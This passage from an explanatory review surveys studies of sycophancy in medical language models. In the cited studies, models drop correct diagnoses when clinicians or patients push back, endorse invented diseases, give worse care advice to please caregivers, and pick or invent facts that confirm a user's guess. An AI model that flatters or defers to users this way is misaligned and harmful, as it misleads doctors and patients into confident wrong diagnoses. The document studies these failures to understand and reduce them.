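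On average, the expert's list raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and the other list lowered it by 5.4 points. The expert's list already contained the right diagnosis, so a model could achieve the gain by copying, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate copying from better reasoning. A doctor learns little when the model names a disease already on her list, although all 21 variants became more likely to rank the right diagnosis first. The loss affects doctors who have missed the diagnosis and therefore need the model most.

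The loss averaged 5.4 points but varied widely between models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lost 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The loss was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 variants.

The models also repeated harmful next steps. Clinicians had graded each step by the worst harm it could cause, on a World Health Organization scale. The table shows the average share of steps that a variant repeated in at least one of its 20 runs, and the share it repeated in more than half of them.

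| Possible harm | Repeated at least once | Repeated in most runs |
|---|---|---|
| mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Most variants repeated a smaller share of the more dangerous steps, so they were somewhat sensitive to danger. But GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. These percentages imply only 27 such steps, so a single step changes a model's figure by almost four percentage points.

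### Asking several times, and admitting doubt

The last column of the table also shows the effect of a possible safeguard. A hospital could run a model 20 times on the same case and show the doctor only the next steps that appear in most runs. Lopez and colleagues calculate that this would cut repetition of potentially fatal steps by 83.5%, but would also remove 20.5% of an expert's helpful steps.

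The 83.5% overstates the benefit for a doctor who would otherwise ask only once. If a model has a 10% chance of suggesting a harmful step in each run, the step has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, but a doctor who asks once has a 10% chance of seeing it. A majority filter also can't remove an error that the model makes consistently. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in most of its runs, and these would pass the filter.

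Lopez and colleagues tested the other safeguard, a change of wording, on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's message, told the model that the user was inexperienced, or did both. A list without the right diagnosis had lowered GPT-5's rate of including that diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and all three changes closed this gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the right diagnosis in 73.0% of runs when the admission of doubt was added, 67.3% with the list alone and 70.5% with no list. With these changes, an expert's list still helped all three models.

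A model should respond roughly this way, because an opinion that the doctor herself doubts has a smaller L. A doctor who is confidently wrong won't add such a statement, but hospital software could add it to every message. The results suggest that this would do little harm when the doctor is right, at least as measured by whether the correct diagnosis appears on the list. But for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the changes did little to return the correct diagnosis to first place.

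The wording also had a mixed effect on harmful steps. Across the three models, the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in most runs fell from 24.2% to 1.2%. The share of potentially fatal steps that appeared in at least one run fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. In GPT-5, one of the wordings raised this share from 40.7% to 51.9%.

### Arguing with the model

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician dispute the model's chosen diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. The table shows how often selected models adopted the clinician's diagnosis, next to their loss from the list without the right diagnosis.

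| Model | Loss from the bad list (points) | Gave in to a right argument | Gave in to a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 11.7 | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 3.9 | 11.9% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 10.4 | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 1.7–4.4 | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |

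GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave in to almost every argument, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right. Qwen3 with reasoning rarely gave in, so a doctor would seldom be able to correct its mistakes. The gap between the last two columns shows how well a model distinguishes right arguments from wrong ones. With reasoning, GPT-5 gave in less often, but its gap fell from about 41 points to about 20, so it was no better at making that distinction. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different cases, and the cases a model gets wrong are probably harder.

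The models were somewhat sensitive to the quality of an argument. In 20 of the 21 variants, they accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis more often than an implausible one. Supporting reasons from the case had opposite effects in different models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% when she only named another disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more often when she gave no reasons (73.9%) than when she did (42.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgement, though they did not test this.

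### Patients who insist

A patient's guess at a diagnosis usually deserves less weight than a doctor's. Manoranjan and colleagues tested whether models reject such guesses more readily the further they are from the truth. They rewrote 1,391 cases from exam questions and published case reports as patients' own accounts of their symptoms. Nine models each played the doctor and ranked five possible diagnoses. Another language model played a patient who stated a belief about the illness and repeated it over three turns without adding symptoms. The wrong beliefs ranged from a plausible alternative, through an unrelated disease and a problem in an unrelated organ, to an invented disease such as "Vorliera syndrome".

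When beliefs about organs are excluded, because a model could not adopt them as diagnoses, 23.2% of conversations ended with the patient's belief as the leading diagnosis. In another 19.5%, the model switched to a third diagnosis, so it changed its leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations. A test that counts only agreement with the patient would miss almost half of these changes.

The models adopted plausible alternative diagnoses more often than average, in 32.1% of conversations, so they took some account of the evidence. But six of the seven models with publicly available weights also adopted invented diseases, and Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, did so half the time. Adopting an invented disease can't be a proper response to evidence, because no symptom is evidence of a disease that does not exist.

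How often the models adopted a patient's belief also depended on how the patient argued for it. They did so most often, in 43.0% of conversations, when patients said that their case was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years. The rate was 12.6% to 21.9% for three other types of patient, such as one who cited another AI system. Manoranjan and colleagues relate this to the case of Joe Riley, a man with leukaemia who refused treatment after an AI system wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication.

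Patients who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Only those with the supposedly rare disease changed it more often (85.7%). An objection counts against the first diagnosis without favouring any particular alternative, so a model might reasonably switch to its second choice if the two were close. But the models also abandoned diagnoses they had given the highest confidence rating. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma trained on medical data, abandoned 1.9% of these when the patient asked a neutral question and 26.7% when the patient expressed doubt. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 93.5% when the patient expressed doubt.

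These changes made the models less accurate. When the patient insisted on a plausible alternative, the share of exam cases in which the model's leading diagnosis was correct fell by 11.3 to 31.9 percentage points, depending on the model. However, the simulated patients were unusually persistent and often used clinical terms that few real patients would know. Manoranjan and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which had made GPT-5 and Qwen3 harder to sway in the clinician experiments.

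Real patients who state a belief may also describe their symptoms in a way that supports it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who emphasised the symptoms that fitted a wrong self-diagnosis and played down the rest. The accuracy of six older models fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. GPT-3.5 dropped from 64.0% to 25.0%, no better than guessing among the four possible answers.

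The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the models conformed to the patients than the proportion of errors that matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues base their conclusion on that proportion, which was more than a third. But with three wrong answers, a third of errors would match by chance, and the proportion could be higher without any conformity because the researchers had picked the most misleading of the three as the belief. The fall in accuracy may also be due as much to the distorted account of the symptoms as to a tendency to agree with the patient.

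When a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, made the diagnosis from the transcript, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most models. This may be because o1-mini had not taken part in the conversation, or because it was better at diagnosis. Telling these explanations apart would have required the original model to diagnose from a transcript of someone else's conversation.

### Caregivers who prefer the worse option

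People also seek advice on behalf of others, and they may want a particular treatment without holding any false belief. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) built 450 cases from clinical guidelines and reference works for *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*. In each case, a parent, a pet owner or the adult child of an elderly person asks a model what care to provide. In one version, the caregiver asks and follows up on the answers. In another, the caregiver says they would prefer an option that is worse for the patient.

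Models can drift into bad advice in any long conversation, so the neutral version serves as a baseline. Mishra and colleagues counted only cases in which a model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate, then recorded how often the model gave inappropriate advice within five turns. The difference in this rate between the two versions shows the effect of the preference.

| Model | Neutral questions | Preference for worse care | Difference (points) |
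|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% | 51 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% | 10 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% | 34 |

Most of Kimi K2.5's bad advice was unrelated to the caregiver's preference, but without the neutral version for comparison, the model would look about as sycophantic as GPT-5.6 Sol. Emotional pressure, appeals to authority and other communication styles had little effect on their own, adding 2.0 to 6.9 points.

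Most models rejected the user's view at first but accepted it later in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases in its first answer, 42.0% by its second and 70.2% by its fifth. In one conversation, it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby who spat up milk, while still stating its clinical objections.

The effect is probably real but smaller than the table's figures. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, rated whether the advice was appropriate, and two medical trainees reviewed a sample of the conversations. In the part of the sample that allowed a direct comparison, the preference increased inappropriate advice by 46.7 points in the model's ratings, but by only 20.0 and 16.7 points in the trainees'.

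Unlike a diagnosis, a preference gives no evidence about which disease the patient has, so L is 1 for any clinical fact. It can still be a good reason to change a care plan, for example if a caregiver can't manage the recommended treatment. It should count for more when the patient expresses it, because competent adults may refuse treatment for themselves. In a set of cases about older adults, however, the preference raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 points when the patient expressed it and by 33.4 points when an adult child did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models asked what the patient wanted, or recommended asking, in only 12.6% of the answers in which they first gave inappropriate advice to a caregiver.

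### Who disagrees, and with what support

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested how much the source of an opinion matters. Seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases and were then told that either experienced clinicians or the patient's medically untrained neighbours had reached a different, wrong diagnosis. Every model's final accuracy was lower when the wrong diagnosis was attributed to clinicians than when it was attributed to neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points.

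MedGemma-27B abandoned a correct diagnosis in 38.3% of all cases after the clinicians' opinion and in 1.6% after the neighbours'. Only about a quarter of its final answers were correct after the clinicians' opinion, so it must have abandoned at least 60% of its initially correct diagnoses. In most of these cases it switched to a wrong diagnosis rather than declining to answer, and 97.2% of those switches were to the one the clinicians had suggested.

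The prompts for clinicians and neighbours also differed in other wording, which explains part of the gap. GPT-5-mini's accuracy differed by about 14 points between the two prompts, but by 6.9 points (64.9% against 71.8%) when Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the source. They ran this second comparison only on GPT-5-mini, so the effect of authority alone on the other models is unknown.

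A model should give experienced clinicians more weight than neighbours, so a difference between the two isn't necessarily a fault. The size of MedGemma's reaction is more troubling, because the model had all the clinical evidence and the clinicians gave no reasons. It also complicates a finding by Manoranjan and colleagues that medical training seemed to make a model less easily swayed by patients. In their experiment, MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a plausible alternative, compared with 79.2% for the original Gemma. Fang and colleagues found that the four medical models were more easily swayed by clinicians than the three general ones on two of the five sets of cases, including the largest. Medical training may make models defer more to doctors as well as teaching them medical facts, but Fang and colleagues did not test the same models before and after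 such training.

Models also respond to how many clinicians support a diagnosis. When Fang and colleagues described a panel of five clinicians split between the right and the wrong diagnosis, every model became more accurate with each additional vote for the right one. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4% with one such vote to 90.0% with four. This response is also reasonable if the clinicians formed their opinions independently. If each is right 70% of the time and picks the other diagnosis otherwise, a vote of four to one has an L of (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 13. If all five saw the same misleading software output, the same vote would provide little more evidence than a single opinion, and the model has no way to detect this.

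Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, compared several kinds of support for an opinion, using 308 multiple-choice questions. For GPT-4o, they counted how often it gave up a right answer when others favoured a particular wrong one:

| Who disagreed | No other information | With a statement that the guideline supports the model |
|---|---|---|
| one physician | 1.4% | 0.0% |
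| three physicians | 22.0% | 0.7% |
| hospital review committee | 24.1% | 1.3% |

The statement about the guideline almost eliminated the effect of disagreement, but GPT-4o never saw the guideline. A false statement of this kind would presumably make a wrong answer just as hard to correct, although Zhu and colleagues tested such statements only with correct answers.

The physician's reasons affected GPT-4o's answers more than rank did. GPT-4o gave up 1.2% of its right answers without reasons or a stated rank. Stating the physician's rank raised this to 3.8%, while adding an invented but plausible clinical argument raised it to 31.2%. Sound arguments led it to correct 93.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 19.6% without them. GPT-4o therefore responded much more to sound arguments than to invented ones.

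In other respects, the models gave too little weight to other people's opinions. Zhu and colleagues told them that a physician had been right in all of the last nine cases and the model itself in none. Anyone who believed this record would side with the physician in nearly every disagreement, but GPT-4o did so in only 18.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 16.6%. Both models also scored slightly lower, by 3 or 4 points, when a medical student suggested the right answer than when nobody suggested anything, although even a mediocre student's suggestion should count in favour of an answer.

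Citing a publication affects models differently from arguing about the case. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with false medical claims in 1.2 million trials. When the user made the claim in the first message, models accepted it more often if it came with several invented sources (3.1%) than with none (2.0%). When the user made the claim after the model had answered correctly, models gave in less often with invented sources (5.7%) than without (8.7%). The models' written reasoning shows that they examined the sources more closely when the claim came after their answer. Users who claimed to be physicians still had 2.62 times the odds of laypeople of getting a model to change a correct answer.

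The rates in that study are far lower than in the experiments on diagnosis, probably because the questions were about established facts. But even when its instructions included the correct answer, the model replaced 6.3% of its correct first answers with the false claim, compared with 7.8% when they didn't.

### Newer and larger models

Larger models are often harder to sway, but size is a poor predictor. In Manoranjan and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B changed its leading diagnosis in 65.2% of conversations about a plausible alternative. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 80.2%, but both models lost about 22 points of accuracy on the exam cases. Qwen3.5-9B, also a small model, changed its diagnosis in only 39.9% of these conversations.

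Newer models generally do better than GPT-4o, which many of these studies include, but their rank depends on the test. When patients insisted on a diagnosis, Claude Sonnet 5 was the least sycophantic of the nine models. It never adopted an invented disease, and it changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations about a plausible alternative. When caregivers preferred worse care, however, it gave in more than any other model except Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.6 Luna was among the models that gave in least to caregivers, but it changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible alternative, usually to one the patient had not suggested.

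Results for a single model can also differ widely between studies. In Lopez and colleagues' test, which used difficult cases and open answers, GPT-4o gave up a right answer in 97.0% of cases when a clinician gave reasons for a plausible wrong diagnosis. In Zhu and colleagues' test, which used multiple-choice questions, it did so in 1.4% of cases when a physician disagreed without giving reasons. Ping and colleagues likewise found that the rate of sycophancy varied more between medical questions than between models. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a model that will contradict its doctors when they are wrong. It would have to test the exact version and settings it plans to use, on its own kinds of cases and with opinions worded as its staff would word them.

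## When the model confirms the user's own mistake

When a model agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis, she keeps the diagnosis and gains a reason to believe it. How much more confident this should make her depends on how often the model would have agreed whether or not she was right.

### How much agreement should count

Suppose a clinician is 60% sure that a patient has pneumonia. An independent adviser agrees with her 85% of the time if she is right and 15% of the time if she is wrong. In 100 cases like this one, she is right in 60, and the adviser agrees in 51 of them. She is wrong in the other 40, and the adviser agrees in 6. Of the 57 cases in which they agree, she is therefore right in 51:

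(0.60 × 0.85) / (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15) = 0.51 / 0.57 ≈ 89%

Now replace the adviser with a model that agrees regardless of the evidence in 60% of cases and judges the rest as the adviser would. If she is right, it agrees with her in 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.85 = 94% of cases. If she is wrong, it still agrees in 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 66%. The same calculation gives

(0.60 × 0.94) / (0.60 × 0.94 + 0.40 × 0.66) = 0.564 / 0.828 ≈ 68%

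| In 100 such cases | Independent adviser | Model that agrees regardless in 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when she is right | 51 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Agrees when she is wrong | 6 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Chance that she is right if it agrees | 89% | 68% |
| Chance that she is right if it disagrees | 21% | 21% |

If she takes the model for an independent adviser, she will be 89% sure when she should be 68% sure. That could keep her from ordering another test, for example if she orders one only when she is less than 80% sure. It also matters if another result arrives anyway. Suppose she is wrong, and the new result is ten times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. It would lower her confidence from 68% to 18%, but from 89% only to 46%, so she would still think pneumonia about as likely as not.

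Asking the model again can make this worse. If she counts a second agreement as another independent opinion, she will be 98% sure, and the same contrary result would still leave her 83% sure. But a model that agreed the first time because of her opinion will probably do so again, so its second answer gives her almost no new evidence.

The 60% in this example is an assumption. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a study by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical queries. However, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. If the clinician's model agreed regardless of whether she was right in 15% of cases, its agreement would justify about 83% confidence, not far below the figure for the independent adviser. She would need to know roughly how sycophantic her model is to judge how much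 confidence its agreement justifies.

### Examples chosen to fit the user's guess

A model can also confirm a mistake by supplying evidence that fits it, without stating an opinion. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths analyse this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They consider someone who has seen some data, d₀, and is choosing between several hypotheses. Her belief in each hypothesis h is p(h | d₀). She picks one, h\*, with probability equal to her belief in it, and tells the model. An unbiased model would give her a new observation from the world, regardless of h\*. The sycophantic model gives her one drawn from p(d | h\*), the distribution of observations she would expect if h\* were true.

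She doesn't know this, so she treats the new observation d₁ as ordinary evidence and applies Bayes' theorem:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

To find her average belief after the reply, Batista and Griffiths multiply this by the probability that she receives d₁ and add up the results for all possible replies. That probability, Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀), is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel. What remains adds up to p(h | d₀), the belief she started with, so on average she learns nothing about the world from the reply.

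In an invented example, a hundred doctors assess a patient who has a clot in the lung. Each doctor puts the probability of pneumonia at 60% and of a clot at 40%. In patients with pneumonia, 80% of findings point to pneumonia and 20% to a clot, and in patients with a clot the percentages are reversed. Sixty doctors mention pneumonia to the model and 40 mention a clot, and the model gives each doctor a finding of the kind her suspicion predicts.

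Of the 60 doctors who mention pneumonia, 48 receive a finding that points to pneumonia, and so do 8 of the 40 who mention a clot. These 56 doctors are now 86% sure of pneumonia. The other 44 receive a finding that points to a clot, and their belief in pneumonia falls to 27%. The average belief in pneumonia across all 100 doctors is still 60%. If the model had reported findings from the actual patient, 80 of the doctors would have received one that points to a clot, and the average would have fallen to 39%.

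The average doesn't show how sure each doctor becomes. Suppose a doctor mentions pneumonia in every message and receives ten findings in total, eight of which point to pneumonia. She ends up more than 99.9% sure of it. A doctor who keeps mentioning a clot becomes equally sure of a clot. Sixty doctors end up almost certain of the wrong diagnosis and 40 of the right one, although none has learned anything about the patient.

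The proof assumes that people pick a hypothesis in proportion to their belief in it. Doctors may instead mention the diagnosis they think most probable. In that case all 100 would mention pneumonia, and one reply would raise their average belief in it from 60% to 74%. Their beliefs would move away from the truth, which is worse than the result Batista and Griffiths derive.

### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. They recruited 557 people through Prolific and asked them to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to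 100. After the first round, the sequences came from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

The chatbot's instructions differed between groups. If a participant guessed "increases by two", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, and one told to contradict it might offer 2-8-14. Another took its sequences from a list of random even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default chatbot was told to run the game but not how to choose the sequences.

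| Sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| chosen by the default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking, and 11.8% found the rule.

People who played with the default chatbot became slightly more confident, although hardly any of them were right. Random sequences made people less confident because they often broke the rule people had guessed. All the groups were supposed to see only sequences that satisfied the true rule, so the chatbot could mislead people without telling them anything false.

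More participants dropped out when the sequences undermined their guesses. The final confidence rating is missing for 16.1% of those with random sequences and 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. These dropouts can't explain the difference in who found the rule. Across all five groups, 53 people gave no final guess. Assuming the groups were of equal size, the success rate with random sequences would still have been about 15% even if all 53 had been in that group and none would have found the rule. The figure for confidence is less certain, because frustrated people may have been the most likely to leave. But if everyone whose rating is missing had kept their initial confidence, the average fall would still have been about 48 points.

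Other comparisons are weaker. Confirming people's guesses rather than contradicting them made a statistically significant difference to their confidence, but not to whether they found the rule. Batista and Griffiths describe the default chatbot as equivalent to the one that had to confirm guesses, but for finding the rule, their test treated any difference below 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, a margin larger than either success rate.

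The experiment also doesn't show why the default chatbot chose confirming examples. Training on approval is one possible reason. Batista and Griffiths suggest another: the model may have taken a request for help as a request to verify the guess. The effect on the participant is the same in either case.

No confirming example could expose the mistake in the puzzle, because every sequence of even numbers that increases by two also satisfies the true rule. In this respect the puzzle is harder than many real problems, though a diagnosis can be similar. Breathlessness and a fast pulse fit both pneumonia and a clot, and a doctor who asks a model what supports pneumonia will get a list of true findings that don't distinguish it from a clot. But sometimes a wrong diagnosis predicts a finding that is absent, so looking for confirmation can reveal the error. Batista and Griffiths note that the puzzle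 is abstract and that little depended on the answer. A doctor also has information that does not come from the chatbot.

### A perfect reasoner in a long conversation

The participants in the number game received biased examples, but they may also have reasoned badly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) rules out bad reasoning by simulating a user who applies Bayes' theorem without error. The paper tries to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. In one case it describes, an accountant with no history of mental illness came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe.

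The simulated user must decide which of two claims is true, and starts out believing both equally. Each round, she states one of them, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim, and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot says whatever will most increase her belief in the claim she has just stated, even if it has to make up a fact. The chatbot is sycophantic in a share π of the rounds and impartial in the rest. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

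A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds on a claim by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4) each time she hears a fact that supports it. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more facts for it than for the true one. With an impartial chatbot, the chance of this is below 1%, however long they talk. The share of users who become sure of the false claim rises with the chatbot's rate of sycophancy, π, and even at 10% it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. At 100%, half of the users became sure of the false claim, because the conversation contained no information and reinforced whichever claim they stated first.

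The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random instead of choosing them to please the user. At every value of π above zero, it led fewer users to the false claim than the sycophantic chatbot did. A random falsehood may contradict the user, and her reply doesn't influence which falsehood comes next.

Chandra and colleagues then tested a sycophantic chatbot that can report only true facts. It resembles a system that looks up its answers in reliable sources but still favours those that please the user. Users came to believe the false claim less often, but the rate still rose with π, because a chatbot with two facts to choose from can usually find one that supports the user's claim. If the user states the false claim, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that both facts contradict her. In the other 64% of rounds, the chatbot has a true fact that supports her, whereas an impartial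 chatbot would have mentioned one in 40% of rounds. With five facts, the 64% would rise to 92%. A long patient record contains many more than five facts, so a model could use it to support most plausible diagnoses without stating anything false.

The user in these simulations reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. The researchers also simulated a user who knows how the chatbot works and tries to estimate its sycophancy as she goes along, and she did much better. If the chatbot was highly sycophantic, she noticed, stopped trusting it and remained unsure which claim was true. The danger was greatest at lower levels, between 10% and 50% sycophancy, where these users still became sure of the false claim significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

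An informed user was more likely to end up with the false belief if the chatbot reported only true facts than if it also invented them. The chatbot that reported only true facts was still safer with an informed user than with an uninformed one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective reporting of true facts is harder to detect than invention, and the numbers in their model support this. If the false claim were true, an impartial chatbot would support it in 60% of rounds. The sycophantic chatbot supports it in 64% of the rounds in which the user states it, so the two situations look almost the same to her. She could tell them apart by stating the opposite claim and seeing whether the chatbot supports that too, but she does so less often as she becomes surer.

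The paper's title overstates the danger to informed users. Ville's inequality, a general result in probability theory, applies to a user who starts with equal belief in both claims and judges correctly how likely each level of sycophancy is. It implies that, averaged over those levels, she will reach 99% confidence in the false claim in at most one conversation in 99. An uninformed user can do so in half of them. In this model, then, knowing about sycophancy removes most of the danger, although a 1% rate would still affect many people if hundreds of millions use a system.

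Real people find it harder than the simulated user does to use the knowledge that a chatbot may be flattering them. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, the accountant and one other, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them and still became more convinced of their beliefs. The simulated user also has no source of information except the chatbot. A clinician can order a scan, but if she is already 99% sure of a wrong diagnosis, even a result that is 20 times as likely under the right one leaves her 83% sure of the wrong one.

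### What agreement does to people

In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues studied how agreement from AI affects people's judgement of their own behaviour. According to the Associated Press, they compared 11 leading AI systems with people on a Reddit forum where users ask for advice. The systems affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than the people did, including in cases of deception and illegal conduct. If people had approved in 40% of cases, for example, the systems would have approved in about 60%.

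The researchers then observed about 2,400 people as they talked with a chatbot about conflicts they had experienced. Those whose chatbot was overly affirming became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot more and preferred it. Batista and Griffiths, citing an earlier version of the study, add that participants rated the sycophantic models as less biased. This is to be expected if people judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, as the invented pathologist did.

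When Cheng and colleagues kept the content of the chatbot's replies but made the wording more neutral, the effect on participants was the same. This is consistent with the earlier finding that models with a warmer tone endorse more false beliefs, because training for warmth changes the content of a model's replies as well as their tone. Cheng and colleagues' result suggests that the content causes the harm, so a hospital could give its model a clinical tone and still have the problem.

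According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues found a similar pattern with opinions. After brief conversations with an agreeable model, people held more extreme views, were more certain of them, and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also considered the agreeable answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

It is unclear how far these results apply to diagnosis. AP mentions the concern that sycophantic systems could lead doctors to confirm their first hunch, but this is a prediction, and none of the participants was making a diagnosis. People who quarrel with a friend want to believe that they behaved well, while a doctor has less of a personal stake in whether a patient has pneumonia or a clot. A quarrel also often has no agreed right answer, and the friend isn't there to object. In a hospital, a scan or a colleague can contradict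 the doctor, and the patient may get worse in a way that the diagnosis can't explain.

Some of the same conditions hold, however. The model's information about the case comes only from the doctor, as the chatbot's information about the quarrel came from only one side, and her account may give no sign that anything is missing. She may also have already told the patient her diagnosis and be reluctant to take it back. Agreement would therefore plausibly make doctors more confident and more trusting of the model too, but the effect could be much larger or smaller. The results probably apply more directly to patients who consult a chatbot about themselves, since they are laypeople who strongly prefer one answer over another.

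Problem solving resembles diagnosis more than personal advice does, because a problem has a right answer. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Saboteurs* that sycophantic language models mislead novices in problem-solving tasks. Chandra and colleagues cite this paper and three others on how people respond when they notice that a chatbot is sycophantic. Some become more sceptical, while others accept the behaviour and even consider it desirable, so noticing sycophancy doesn't guarantee that a person will discount it. Trained clinicians may not respond as novices do, because they know more about the problem. That knowledge seems to have protected the advanced residents in the breast imaging simulation.

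### Experts who make the same mistake as the software

False confirmation can also happen without sycophancy, when an expert and a model that has no access to her opinion are wrong in the same direction. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of false confirmation among the 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells with and without AI.

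Rosbach and colleagues first looked at cases in which the expert's first estimate, the system's figure and the expert's final estimate were all too high or all too low. In these cases, the closer the first estimate was to the system's figure, the closer the final estimate was too. For every 10 points between the first estimate and the system's figure, about 6 remained after the expert's final estimate. But this would also happen if experts always moved about 40% of the way towards the system's figure, whether or not it agreed with them. The researchers recognised this problem and made a second comparison.

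They split the cases in which the expert's first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five points into two groups. In the first group, the system's figure was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In the second, it was more than 15 points from that estimate. They then fitted each group with an equation like the one for anchoring.

| System's figure | Weight of the first estimate | Weight of the system's figure |
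|---|---|---|
| close to the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| far from the first estimate | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts gave more weight to wrong advice that resembled their own wrong judgement. The experts were also more confident in their final estimates when the system's figure was close to their first one.

The comparison of weights is less convincing than it looks. When two numbers are always within 15 points of each other, they rise and fall together from image to image, so it is hard to determine which one the expert followed. The two groups also differed in more than closeness, because only the first had to contain wrong advice. More seriously, the analysis includes only final estimates that were wrong. If an expert realised that she and the system had both been mistaken and corrected her estimate, it was excluded. The analysis therefore can't show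 how often confirmation prevents people from correcting themselves.

The difference in weight would matter little in practice. If the system's figure is 10 points from the expert's, raising the weight she gives it from 0.43 to 0.60 moves her final estimate by less than two points. The added confidence is the greater danger, because a pathologist who is sure of a wrong figure has no reason to count the cells or ask a colleague.

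Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse. Time pressure made experts rely on the system more overall, but their final agreement with it seemed to depend less on how close its estimate was to their first one. Perhaps hurried experts relied on the system whether or not its estimate matched their own.

The term false confirmation comes from a study by Rosenbacke, in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with AI help. When the system confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians changed it, and Rosbach and colleagues report that such cases made up two thirds of all errors in the study. This shows that false confirmation can be common, but not how many of those errors it caused, because physicians without advice might have kept their first diagnosis almost as often. To find out, researchers would have to start with doctors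 who had made the same mistake, have the system confirm it for some and give the others no advice, then show them all a test result that points to the right diagnosis.

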